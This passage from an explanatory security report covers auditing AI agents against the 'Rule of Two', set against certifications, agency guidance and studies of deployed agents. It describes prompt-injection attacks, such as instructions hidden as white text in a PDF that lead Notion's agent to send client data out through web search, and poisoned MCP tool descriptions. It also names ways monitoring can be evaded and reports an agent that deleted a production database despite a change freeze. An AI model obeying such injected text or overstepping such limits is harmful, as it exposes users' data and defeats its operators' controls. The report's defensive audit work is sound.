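Changing the model doesn't change the verdict if software outside the model enforces the limits the agent relies on. The change matters more if the provider's service includes its own web search or memory, which could add a property nobody has labelled. It also matters if the organisation accepted a risk because attacks on the old model rarely succeeded.

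A new owner can widen an agent's access without changing its code. If the agent works through its creator's account and the creator leaves, a colleague may reconnect it with their own account, which could have much wider access.

Organisations may also relax an approval requirement because the agent has behaved well, which AWS recommends in some cases. AWS suggests recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, then moving from approval beforehand to review afterward, and eventually to full autonomy for particular kinds of operation. It also recommends keeping some limits permanently and restoring human approval if the evidence calls for it.

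Switching from approving an agent's actions in advance to reviewing them afterward could make the agent fail the Rule of Two. If it has all three properties and passes only because a person approves its actions, reviewing an email after it has been sent doesn't count as supervision. Months of good decisions are also weak evidence that the agent would resist an attack, since most or all of the requests in that period may have been harmless. The organisation would need to remove one of the three properties before it stopped requiring approval.

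### What continuous monitoring adds

Between scheduled audits, monitoring software can compare the agent's current tools, permissions and settings with the versions the auditor approved. It can also check the agent's behaviour for signs of an attack. The comparison is more useful for keeping the auditor's verdict up to date, because it can reveal an unsafe change before anyone exploits it.

Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security describes, propose measuring "attack surface minutes", or how long a vulnerability remains exploitable before controls contain it. An organisation could similarly measure how long an agent operates without a valid audit pass. If someone adds a tool at nine in the morning and the comparison runs at midnight, that time is 15 hours. An hourly comparison would reduce it to an hour at most.

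To monitor behaviour, an organisation first needs to know what is normal. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Rules designed for human users don't suit agents. For example, older security software can flag a correctly working coding agent as an intruder because it starts many processes at once.

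The 30-day baseline has several weaknesses:

- The highest-risk agents keep running while the organisation collects the data. Rittenhouse and Johnson rely on denying tool calls by default during that time, since this works without any knowledge of normal behaviour.
- An attacker who is already active during the month becomes part of what the software treats as normal.
- If the agent's software changes every day, the data describes some 30 different versions and may fit none of them well.

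AWS's *Agentic security*, which promotes the same guidance along with the company's monitoring products, recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These would help when agents are updated often, but a baseline that adapts by itself could also adapt to an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour gradually. Anyone using one should require a person to approve every change to the list of permitted tools, records and destinations.

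Behavioural monitoring also catches some attacks better than others. If the support agent suddenly opens 5,000 records in an hour, almost any rule will detect it. If it reveals one customer's address in one email, that reply is hard to detect among about 12,000 others from the same month, because its length and recipient are normal. A fixed rule would work better for this kind of leak. Software could compare the customer number of every record the agent opens with the logged-in customer's number, and raise an alarm at the first mismatch. That rule needs no baseline, so the retailer could use it from the first day.

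An alarm helps only if a response follows quickly. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose that software suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person. The response would revoke the agent's credentials, block outgoing traffic, disable its tools, preserve its state for investigators, restrict its data and increase logging. The logs must be out of the agent's reach, as AWS notes, because a hijacked agent that can edit them can remove the evidence.

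The retailer could apply the same automatic suspension to changes in the agent's settings. If the comparison finds a tool, permission or version that the auditor hasn't approved, the software could disable the affected tool, or the whole agent if it can't isolate the change, until somebody has reviewed it. This would interrupt the service whenever a team forgot to announce an update, so it makes most sense for agents whose worst outcome would be hard to undo.

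## What do standards, certifiers and regulators require?

Certifiers, cyber agencies and regulators mostly ask for measures related to the Rule of Two, such as an inventory, narrow permissions and human approval for serious actions. The rule itself, that no unsupervised agent may combine untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B) and outward action (C), is still a design rule that companies can choose to adopt. Much of the outside guidance is also voluntary, and a company can follow it carefully and still run an agent that breaks the rule.

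### Certifying an organisation and testing an agent

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the controls the supplier uses to protect data. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Both mainly cover whether the organisation has suitable procedures, assigns responsibility and does what it promised. An audit against the Rule of Two instead examines what one agent could do if an attacker controlled the model.

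The retailer with the customer-support agent could do well on the first kind of assessment and badly on the second. It has a written AI policy, a named owner for every agent and a yearly risk assessment. Managers review access each quarter and sign the results. An assessor who samples these records finds that everyone followed the procedure. The risk assessment mentions prompt injection, and the owner has accepted the risk. But the agent reads email from anyone, can open every customer's record and sends replies without approval, so a stranger can still get another customer's address.

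A company can also fail an assessment of its procedures even though its agent's design stops the theft. For example, a small shop might have no AI policy but run an agent whose search tool opens only the logged-in customer's record. The assessor would have reason to fail the shop, because the staff might not notice if an update removed the login check.

According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, SOC 2 has a related gap because it covers how a supplier separates customers' data in its infrastructure but not what happens to the data as an agent reasons. Even if two customers' records are in separate databases, an agent that can read both may put one customer's details into an answer to the other.

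### AIUC-1, a certification for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says it is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and covers prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, which existing certifications do not.

AIUC certification combines tests of the agent with an audit of the organisation. BSI, the British standards body, audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing for help with certification, describes 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Auditors review the operational controls once a year, and testers examine the agent at the start and then at least every quarter. Since half of the listed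 controls are optional, two certified agents may have quite different protection.

Resilient Cyber lists nine security requirements:

- adversarial robustness testing;
- detection of adversarial inputs;
- management of technical disclosures;
- prevention of endpoint scraping;
- input filtering;
- prevention of unauthorised agent actions;
- enforcement of access privileges;
- protection of the deployment environment;
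- limits on how much the agent's output exposes.

Several of these headings relate to A, B or C. For example, enforcing access privileges can limit sensitive access, and preventing unauthorised actions can limit outward action. But none of them describes a limit on combining the three. An agent could have all three and still get good test results because the attacks the tester tried happened to fail.

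The certificate's source matters as well. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference collection on software quality, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company. That doesn't make the testing poor, but a buyer should find out what the testers did before relying on the result. These questions would help:

- Which version of the agent did the testers examine, and with which tools and credentials?
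- Did they adapt their attacks when the first ones failed?
- Did anyone make the forbidden tool calls directly, as if the model had already obeyed an attacker?
- Which optional controls did the auditors assess?

If no tester made the forbidden calls directly, the tests mostly measured the model rather than the controls around it. Either way, the buyer's settings need a separate check, because a certified agent can gain untrusted input, sensitive access or outward action when a customer connects it to a mailbox or a customer database.

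### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, the software security foundation behind the AIVSS vulnerability score, also publishes a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the current edition to 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes these risks from it:

- agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do;
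- supply chain vulnerabilities;
- unexpected code execution;
- poisoning of memory and context;
- insecure communication between agents;
- exploitation of people's trust in agents.

Each entry in the list has a description, common vulnerability patterns, example attacks and steps to reduce the risk, according to the security vendor Fidelis Security. More than 100 practitioners, researchers and vendor security teams contributed. The list is useful for finding gaps in an audit plan, particularly for risks that the Rule of Two doesn't address.

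The list doesn't define how much protection is enough, so it isn't a pass mark. The retailer could record a measure against each risk, such as an injection filter for goal hijack, pinned software versions for the supply chain, and a monthly review of the agent's memory. One email could still get past the filter and make the agent look up a customer and send the customer's address to a stranger. This attack uses the tools the retailer gave the agent, in the way they normally work, and needs no malicious package, poisoned memory or unexpected code.

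Counting the measures could also make an agent look less safe than it is. An agent that never communicates with other agents, for example, doesn't need protection for such communication. To turn the list into a test, someone has to define what counts as a failure for each risk, as Li and colleagues did with their ten graph rules.

The 2026 list also introduces a principle called least agency, which Aikido, another security vendor, explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency also limits what it may do without approval, which makes it closer to Meta's rule. But the principle doesn't specify which agents need an approval gate, whereas Meta's rule requires one for any agent that combines A, B and C in one session.

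### Joint guidance from six cyber agencies

The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced its release on 1 May. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and creates no legal duties.

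Its recommendations cover much of what an auditor needs:

| Subject | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it |
| Tools | Allow only approved tools and versions, and check them regularly |
| Access | Give each agent the least privilege its task requires, and check authorisation at every request |
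| Classification | Rate the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| Approval | Require a person's approval before high-impact actions, and let designers or operators decide which actions those are |
| Separation | Use separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them |
| Records | Log tool use, and keep agents from writing to the logs |

The recommended registry is stronger than an ordinary inventory. If software blocks every unregistered agent, an employee who builds one soon has a reason to report it. This works only where the agent needs its own identity, because an agent that uses an employee's credentials looks like the employee and gets through.

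#### Permissions that go out of date

One of the agencies' scenarios involves an agent much like the retailer's, one that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation running it adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so it can call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

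An auditor who inspected the permissions at the start would have found a valid authorisation. The useful test is to withdraw a permission while the agent is running and then retry the action. If the action still succeeds, the system is using an old authorisation decision.

#### Stricter and looser than the Rule of Two

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, which would allow an agent to read untrusted email and open private records if it couldn't change or send anything. The agencies' advice would presumably exclude that agent because of the records.

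The advice is looser in other respects. It sets no limit on an agent holding A, B and C together, and it lets the organisation decide which tasks are low-risk. A team could classify answering delivery questions as low-risk because each answer is harmless, and overlook that the search tool can open every customer's record. The three-property test would catch this because it is based on the agent's access, not its task.

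The agencies suggest human checkpoints where an error would have serious consequences, such as when data leaves the organisation's network (network egress). If a company reliably required human approval for all such traffic, the support agent could not email a customer's address outside the company without approval. The company would still need to require approval for changes to internal records to cover everything in Meta's definition of C.

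The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a human approver when the stakes are high. An auditor should be careful about counting approval by agents as supervision, because if the approving agents read the same malicious email as the first agent, the text that fooled it may also fool them.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn about the tests on which certificates depend. Results may change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, leaving gaps that they say make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They still recommend regular testing, but these limits are a reason to ask for evidence of the agent's permissions as well as its test scores.

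### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. A control overlay adapts such a catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents could therefore give auditors a much more exact list of controls than general advice.

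NIST hasn't yet released control overlays for AI agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The 20 October 2026 version of the page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone searching for the agent overlays may need both names.

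NIST's overlay for agents doesn't exist yet, so no supplier can truthfully claim to comply with it today, and the wait may be long. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists the volume on agents last of five, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. It also planned to publish public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but the October page lists neither. Even the finished overlays would be optional for many users, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

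### Singapore's framework and its financial regulator

Singapore has a general framework for agents and separate guidelines for financial firms. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed the general framework, which the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends technical and non-technical measures for organisations that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

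The financial regulator's guidelines carry more weight. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They cover AI agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a record by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. MAS calls them supervisory expectations. They aren't legislation, but a bank that disregards them has to explain itself to its supervisor.

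The MAS guidelines take effect in two stages. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first stage covers oversight, the inventory and risk assessment, and the second covers controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) puts the second stage one day later, but Digital Policy Alert gives the same date as The Business Times.

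#### What goes into the inventory

The Straits Times reports that the AI inventory should record details such as approved modes of use, training data and who is accountable. The draft went further in some respects, and Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* lists purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies, lifecycle stage, risk rating, validation status, roles and links to documents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) asked for an accurate, up-to-date inventory and a clear process for identifying AI use across the firm.

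A bank could complete all these fields, listing a mailbox under "data" or "dependencies", without noting that strangers can send email to it. The bank could add the fields needed for an audit against the Rule of Two while it builds the inventory for 2027, which would take less work than asking every owner again later.

#### When basic rules are enough

MAS lets institutions apply lighter governance where poor AI performance is unlikely to do material harm. Examples in The Straits Times include drafting emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. In such cases, basic policies are enough, such as a ban on entering confidential information.

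An institution needs to check an agent's access before using this exemption, because an inventory could list products with very different risks as "drafting emails". An employee who pastes a harmless paragraph into a chat program and asks for better wording creates little risk. An assistant that reads the employee's mailbox and sends the finished messages has the same permissions as Meta's Email-Bot and breaks the Rule of Two. Under the guidelines, a risk assessment should consider how much autonomy the system has as well as what could go wrong, which would help the institution tell the two products apart.

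MAS may become more specific about agents, as it plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Fintech News Singapore also describes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework the industry could use but is not required to follow. It covers how agents' actions are authorised, when human oversight begins and what is recorded about important decisions.

### How the requirements compare

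| Document | Legal force | Date | Relevant duty or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary certification | Launched in 2025 | Yearly audit and at least quarterly tests; enforce access privileges and prevent unauthorised actions |
| OWASP Top 10 | None | 9 December 2025 | Reduce ten kinds of risk; grant only the autonomy a task needs |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | 22 January 2026 | Use technical and non-technical measures to reduce the risks of agents |
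| Six-agency guidance | Advice | 1 May 2026 | Keep a registry, apply least privilege and require approval for high-impact actions |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations | Issued 7 October 2026; apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | Keep an inventory, assess risk and autonomy, and apply human oversight in proportion |
| NIST overlays for agents | Optional; not yet released | Planned for 2027 | None yet |

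These documents don't replace the law. A retailer whose agent reveals a customer's address may be liable under data protection law, whatever certificates it holds. Companies operating in the EU must also establish separately what the binding EU AI Act requires of them.

Of the entries in the table, the MAS guidelines are the closest to a binding rule. Published accounts of them mention no ban on combining untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action. The guidelines set related expectations, as the cyber agencies do.

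### Why least privilege isn't the same test

Least privilege removes access that a task doesn't need. If the task needs untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action, an agent can follow the principle fully and still have all three. The support agent has to read customers' emails, look up orders and send replies. Even if the retailer removes the agent's web tool, refund permission and access to the staff directory, a stranger may still be able to steal an address with an email.

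An agent can also pass the Rule of Two while violating least privilege. For example, an agent that summarises public reviews for a manager might be given access to every personnel file by mistake. If it can't change anything or send data outside, it has only two of the three properties, untrusted input and sensitive access. The auditor should still have the access removed, because the manager might see files they aren't entitled to, and because adding one tool could give the agent the third property.

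An organisation therefore needs both checks, and its audit file should record them separately. If an agent refuses a request for another customer's record, that refusal can show a regulator or certifier evidence of least privilege, and it can also be used to assess sensitive access (B) under the Rule of Two. The file should identify the Rule of Two as the organisation's own standard. Otherwise, a manager could think that failing it breaks the law, or that a certificate proves the agent passed it.

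## What have audits of deployed agents found?

In June 2026, an assessment of 100 agent products found the lethal trifecta in 98% of them. The assessment used public evidence about the products' default settings and involved no attacks. Two other studies that year ran tests, one on MCP servers open to the internet and one on agents in a laboratory. None of the three sampled agents as organisations have configured them, so they show what an auditor should expect to find, but not how many agents in use combine untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B) and outward action (C) without supervision.

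### AIRQ's assessment of 100 products

Adversa AI, the security vendor that leads AIRQ, published the assessment on 3 June. It covers ten product classes, including coding agents, browser agents, assistants built into office software and agents that work on company databases. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, to be included a product needed real-world adoption, enough public evidence to score, and at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, keeping persistent memory and breaking a task into steps. Chat-only products were ineligible.

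These criteria make a high figure more likely, because a product that acts and uses tools already has much of what the trifecta requires. A company's own agents may include many simpler ones, such as a script that sorts scanned invoices into folders.

In eight of the ten classes, every product had the trifecta. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data-engineering agent. Adversa AI's report describes the third property once as outbound action and once as the ability to execute tools, so it is not entirely clear what Adversa AI counted. A tool that only deletes files would meet the second description but not the first. The published method, which follows Willison's version, would not count it.

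The method also does not account for mitigations when counting the trifecta. A product that requires a person to approve every outgoing message still counts, although it could pass Meta's Rule of Two. The 98% is therefore the share of products that ship with the trifecta, and the share that would fail the Rule of Two could be lower.

Adversa AI's report attributes the lower risk of conversational agents and read-only analytics agents to a missing property, but its own count gives reason to doubt this explanation. Every conversational agent in the sample has all three properties, and only one data-engineering agent lacks any of them. Agents in the lower-risk classes therefore still need to be checked for the combination.

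#### What the 11% means

The most quoted figure is that only 11% of the products are both capable and well defended. It comes from AIRQ's four quadrants:

| Quadrant | Attack surface, of 10 | Defence, of 15 | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

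AIRQ scored the products without attacking them, so it isn't a penetration test. Press coverage nonetheless presented the scores as test results. Help Net Security ran the headline *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, and SecurityWeek ran *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*.

In AIRQ, 44% of products reached the defence threshold, including the 11% in the top quadrant and the 33% classed as Tight Operators. The Tight Operators missed the top quadrant because their attack surface scored below 5, which AIRQ treats as a sign of limited features.

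For many products, that distinction depends on a small difference in score. Any product with the trifecta gets an attack surface score of at least 4.8. Since 49 products scored below 5 and only two of the 100 lacked the trifecta, at least 47 must have scored between 4.8 and 5, assuming the 98% figure and the 4.8 minimum are based on the same conditions. Adversa AI acknowledges that several well-controlled infrastructure tools missed the top quadrant for this reason.

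A demonstrated attack can improve a product's quadrant as well as its score. For example, if a product's attack surface factors give it exactly 4.8 and its defence score is 9, the first demonstrated attack on its tool execution raises its attack surface score to 5.1 and moves it into the Fortified Leader quadrant.

At least nine of the 11 Fortified Leaders also fail the three-property test, because only two agents in the whole sample don't have the trifecta.

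#### Unverified defences and good logs

Adversa AI also reports that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. The 83% is a share of the defence points it awarded. Published research, inspectable code or documented compliance supported the other 17%. Under AIRQ's evidence rules, points in the 83% could be based on a vendor's technical documentation or on inference about the product's design.

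The figure does not mean that 83% of the defences are missing or would fail. The claim in the report's summary that 83% "rest on no public evidence" is too strong, since AIRQ scores products from public evidence, including vendors' documents. The project's lead, Eugene Neelou, told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public sources instead of confidential vendor documents. Under that definition, a vendor's public documentation would count as independent, so the contradiction remains.

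The 83% also makes the quadrant placements less reliable. If a product had exactly 7 defence points and an average share of them were verified, an outsider could check about one. An auditor who accepted its place among the well-defended products would be relying mostly on the vendor's account.

In 37% of the products, logging scored well but the four kinds of defence that prevent or limit harm (input filters, isolation, action controls and output filters) scored poorly. Such logs can help an investigator after a theft, but they don't count as supervision.

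Adversa AI also found that 38% of the products can complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Help Net Security calls these "a further 38 percent", which suggests a separate group of products. But the original report doesn't rule out an overlap, so the two figures can't be added to make 75%.

Adversa AI found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certifications and its agent's scores for four of the five kinds of defence. It treated the fifth, monitoring, separately because a certification helps a product earn full marks for it. However, most of the defence scores in the comparison are unverified.

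#### Patterns that the scoring helps create

Coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer had the widest attack surfaces, the largest blast radiuses and the weakest defences. None of the computer agents scored any points for output filters. Office assistants and agents for business processes were among the best defended, often because they inherited access controls from the software around them. Adversa AI considers such conclusions about classes robust, but not the exact ranking of the classes.

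Some of the other patterns follow partly from the formulas. Whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius in the assessment. But the blast radius score gives a fifth of its weight to code execution and more to files, credentials and deployment, which an agent usually reaches through tools. Adversa AI also reports that sandboxing reduces residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a cloud service or container by about 6. Since the project attacked no agents, these ratios can't measure how many attacks a sandbox stops.

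#### Applying the results inside an organisation

An organisation with 200 agents can't conclude that 196 of them have the trifecta, because it may have changed the default settings and probably runs agents that its staff built. To estimate the share of agents that break the Rule of Two, researchers would have to sample agents from several organisations' inventories, including shadow agents, and classify each one by its actual configuration. AIRQ didn't do this, and surveys of inventories cover how many agents organisations have and how they manage them, but not the agents' combined access.

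Organisations could also publish their own results. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs is a useful example because it included the total as well as the number of runs in which a Claude model broke into real systems. But the review covered hacking evaluations, not the agents Anthropic uses in its daily work, and it didn't check for the three properties.

It is also unknown how often two auditors would reach the same verdict. Adversa AI expects differences between raters to be "bounded but real" but gives no figure. It claims that its automated pipeline produces extremely close base scores from the same evidence, but consistency within one pipeline is weak evidence that two people would agree on whether a wiki is untrusted or a public account is a sensitive system.

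Neelou and the assessment's other two lead authors are affiliated with Adversa, a security vendor that benefits from alarming results. This matters more for the defence scores, which depend on much more judgement, than for the trifecta count, which a buyer can check for any one product by reading its documentation.

### A scan of public MCP servers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that were actually running and open to the internet, where strangers as well as agents may be able to call their tools. Padilla, an independent researcher, ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026:

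1. A program called Petrel collected possible server addresses from 11 sources, such as security certificate records, software package libraries, MCP directories and internet-wide scanners. The last scan began with 4,110 candidates.
2. Petrel sent each address MCP's opening message and kept those that replied correctly. The four scans confirmed 640 different servers.
3. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them. Some of its 34 modules examine a server's descriptions and settings, and others call its tools with test inputs. Padilla left out the tests that could overload a server.
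4. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the software.

#### Servers without OAuth

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though a server without OAuth can still restrict access by requiring an API key or a fixed access token. In the scan of 21 July, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

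Padilla did not run the tests on servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, so the sample underrepresents protected servers, which also affects the percentage. A larger survey, cited in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had no authentication. Either rate would be serious among servers that hold private data.

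An open server is a problem even if the agent that uses it passes the audit. If the retailer put its customer-record tool on a public MCP server that required no login, a stranger could call the tool directly and read the records, without needing prompt injection. The request would bypass any approval gate in the agent. The auditor should therefore try to call each remote server without credentials, from outside the company's network.

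#### Tools that run commands

The 640 servers offered 687 tools that appeared able to run commands on the server's computer without requiring credentials. Padilla identified these tools mainly from their names, descriptions and accepted inputs, and sent only harmless test commands. Some of the tools may run in a sandbox, where a command can do little damage.

The 687 tools also don't represent 687 servers, because one server can offer many tools. Padilla rated 41 servers critical in the scan of 21 July and describes these as the ones with unauthenticated command execution. They would make up 9% of the servers confirmed that day.

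One published vulnerability shows why a tool that fetches web pages may need to be labeled as having sensitive access. A document-processing server had a tool that accepted any address, including the cloud provider's internal metadata service, which can provide credentials. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond when given that address and 0.3 seconds when given a comparison address. Padilla treats the delay as proof that the server could reach the service, but the server might instead have been waiting for a connection that failed. He didn't retrieve any credentials. The maintainer fixed the flaw by limiting the tool to approved domains.

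#### Servers that disappeared

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone by 24 July. Padilla takes the disappearances as a sign that developers release servers without a security review, though the scan can't show whether anyone reviewed them. He also mentions more ordinary explanations, such as temporary previews, restarted hosting and developers' laptops going offline. Nine of the 41 critical servers also disappeared, but they may not have been repaired, since a server can return at another address with the same flaw.

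An agent that depends on a server run by someone else needs more frequent checks, because an organisation can't pin that server's code as it can pin a package installed on its own machines.

Padilla's scan covered only 640 servers, about 3% of the 21,000 public MCP endpoints that the scanning company Censys counted in May. The study excludes servers that run on users' own machines, which may be the majority. It also excludes attacks in which a document misleads the agent, and it doesn't identify which agents use the servers. Padilla built the scanning tools and checked the findings alone, and he asks other researchers to repeat the work.

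### Poisoned tool descriptions

An MCP server sends the agent a written description of each tool, which the model reads when deciding which tool to call. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in these descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, measured how often this attack works and whether the agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, prevents it.

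The researchers tested 11 frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's API without a framework. Each test agent was connected to two MCP servers. The legitimate server could read and write files and send web requests, and the malicious one supplied a poisoned tool. The workspace contained a fake secret, and a separate server stood in for the attacker's server and recorded any request it received. The user then gave the agent a harmless task. They ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models on each of the 12 set-ups, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

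After they excluded errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The evidence for success varied:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% |

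The secret therefore arrived in 2.8% of all valid runs, which probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained.

#### Models mattered more than frameworks

Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that intentionally checked descriptions for malicious instructions. The two lowest rates among the set-ups were side effects of other features. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, rejects tools with duplicate names, and 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks needed.

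Although the averages were similar, the success rate with Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine set-ups. In five frameworks, the researchers' own connecting code kept the malicious tool when two tools had the same name. Those frameworks' adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools, so a company's installation might have stopped some of these attacks by accident.

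The results were stable across two full runs. The overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual verdicts stayed the same. But the attacks used published techniques and did not adapt to each model, so a low rate may partly reflect the model's training on similar examples.

#### What an auditor should change

Tool descriptions belong in the inventory alongside mailboxes and web pages because they are also sources of text. An agent that reads only internal documents still has untrusted input (A) if an outside supplier can change its tool descriptions. Calling a tool on a supplier's remote server is also an outward action (C), even if the tool is described as only doing arithmetic, because the supplier receives whatever the agent includes in the call.

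Organisations can't expect the framework developers to deal with this. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. An organisation that uses either framework has to decide for itself which servers to trust.

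Scanning tool descriptions helps only a little. The researchers' simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language or arrived in a tool's response instead of its description. Approving each description once and blocking the tool if the description changes would stop a supplier from poisoning the description later, but not from delivering the attack in a response.

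### From demonstrations to known harm

Notion, an application for notes and documents, released version 3.0 with AI agents in September 2025. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* describes an attack in which someone hides instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. The agent reads the file, collects confidential client data and sends it out through its web search tool.

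All three properties are present:

- **Untrusted input (A):** the PDF, which an outsider can write.
- **Sensitive access (B):** the client list in the workspace.
- **Outward action (C):** the search tool, because the agent can put the stolen data into a web address and submit it as a search.

An auditor could most easily miss the search tool, because search is usually a weak channel for sending data out. Here the query contained an address the attacker controlled, so the auditor has to find out whether a search tool will also contact an address the model gives it. Under the three-property test, a sound fix would prevent the tool from contacting such addresses, or disable it once the agent has opened private data. A filter for white text would not stop instructions hidden some other way.

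Schneier on Security describes how the data theft works but mentions no customer who lost data. Similarly, Adversa AI reports that confirmed real-world compromises of agents mostly involve the supply chain, such as connectors, packages and marketplaces, while attacks that go from an injected instruction to a harmful action come largely from laboratories and red teams. One confirmed campaign spread malicious skills through an agent marketplace, where they were installed hundreds of thousands of times, and stole large sums. In another case, which involved no attacker, an agent deleted a production database despite an order to freeze changes.

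The Rule of Two doesn't directly address either of these cases, so an organisation that checks only the three properties could still suffer the kinds of loss best documented today. The organisation should also examine its suppliers' code and limit destructive actions.

Thefts by prompt injection may also be more common than the confirmed cases suggest. Logs often record an agent's actions under the employee whose account it uses, so an attack can look like ordinary work.

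This makes it hard to tell whether audits reduce incidents. None of the three studies followed agents over time or compared audited agents with similar unaudited ones. Such a comparison would need to account for differences in detection, because an organisation that audits its agents probably keeps better logs and notices more attacks. Its agents could then appear to have more incidents than those of an organisation that doesn't check for them.
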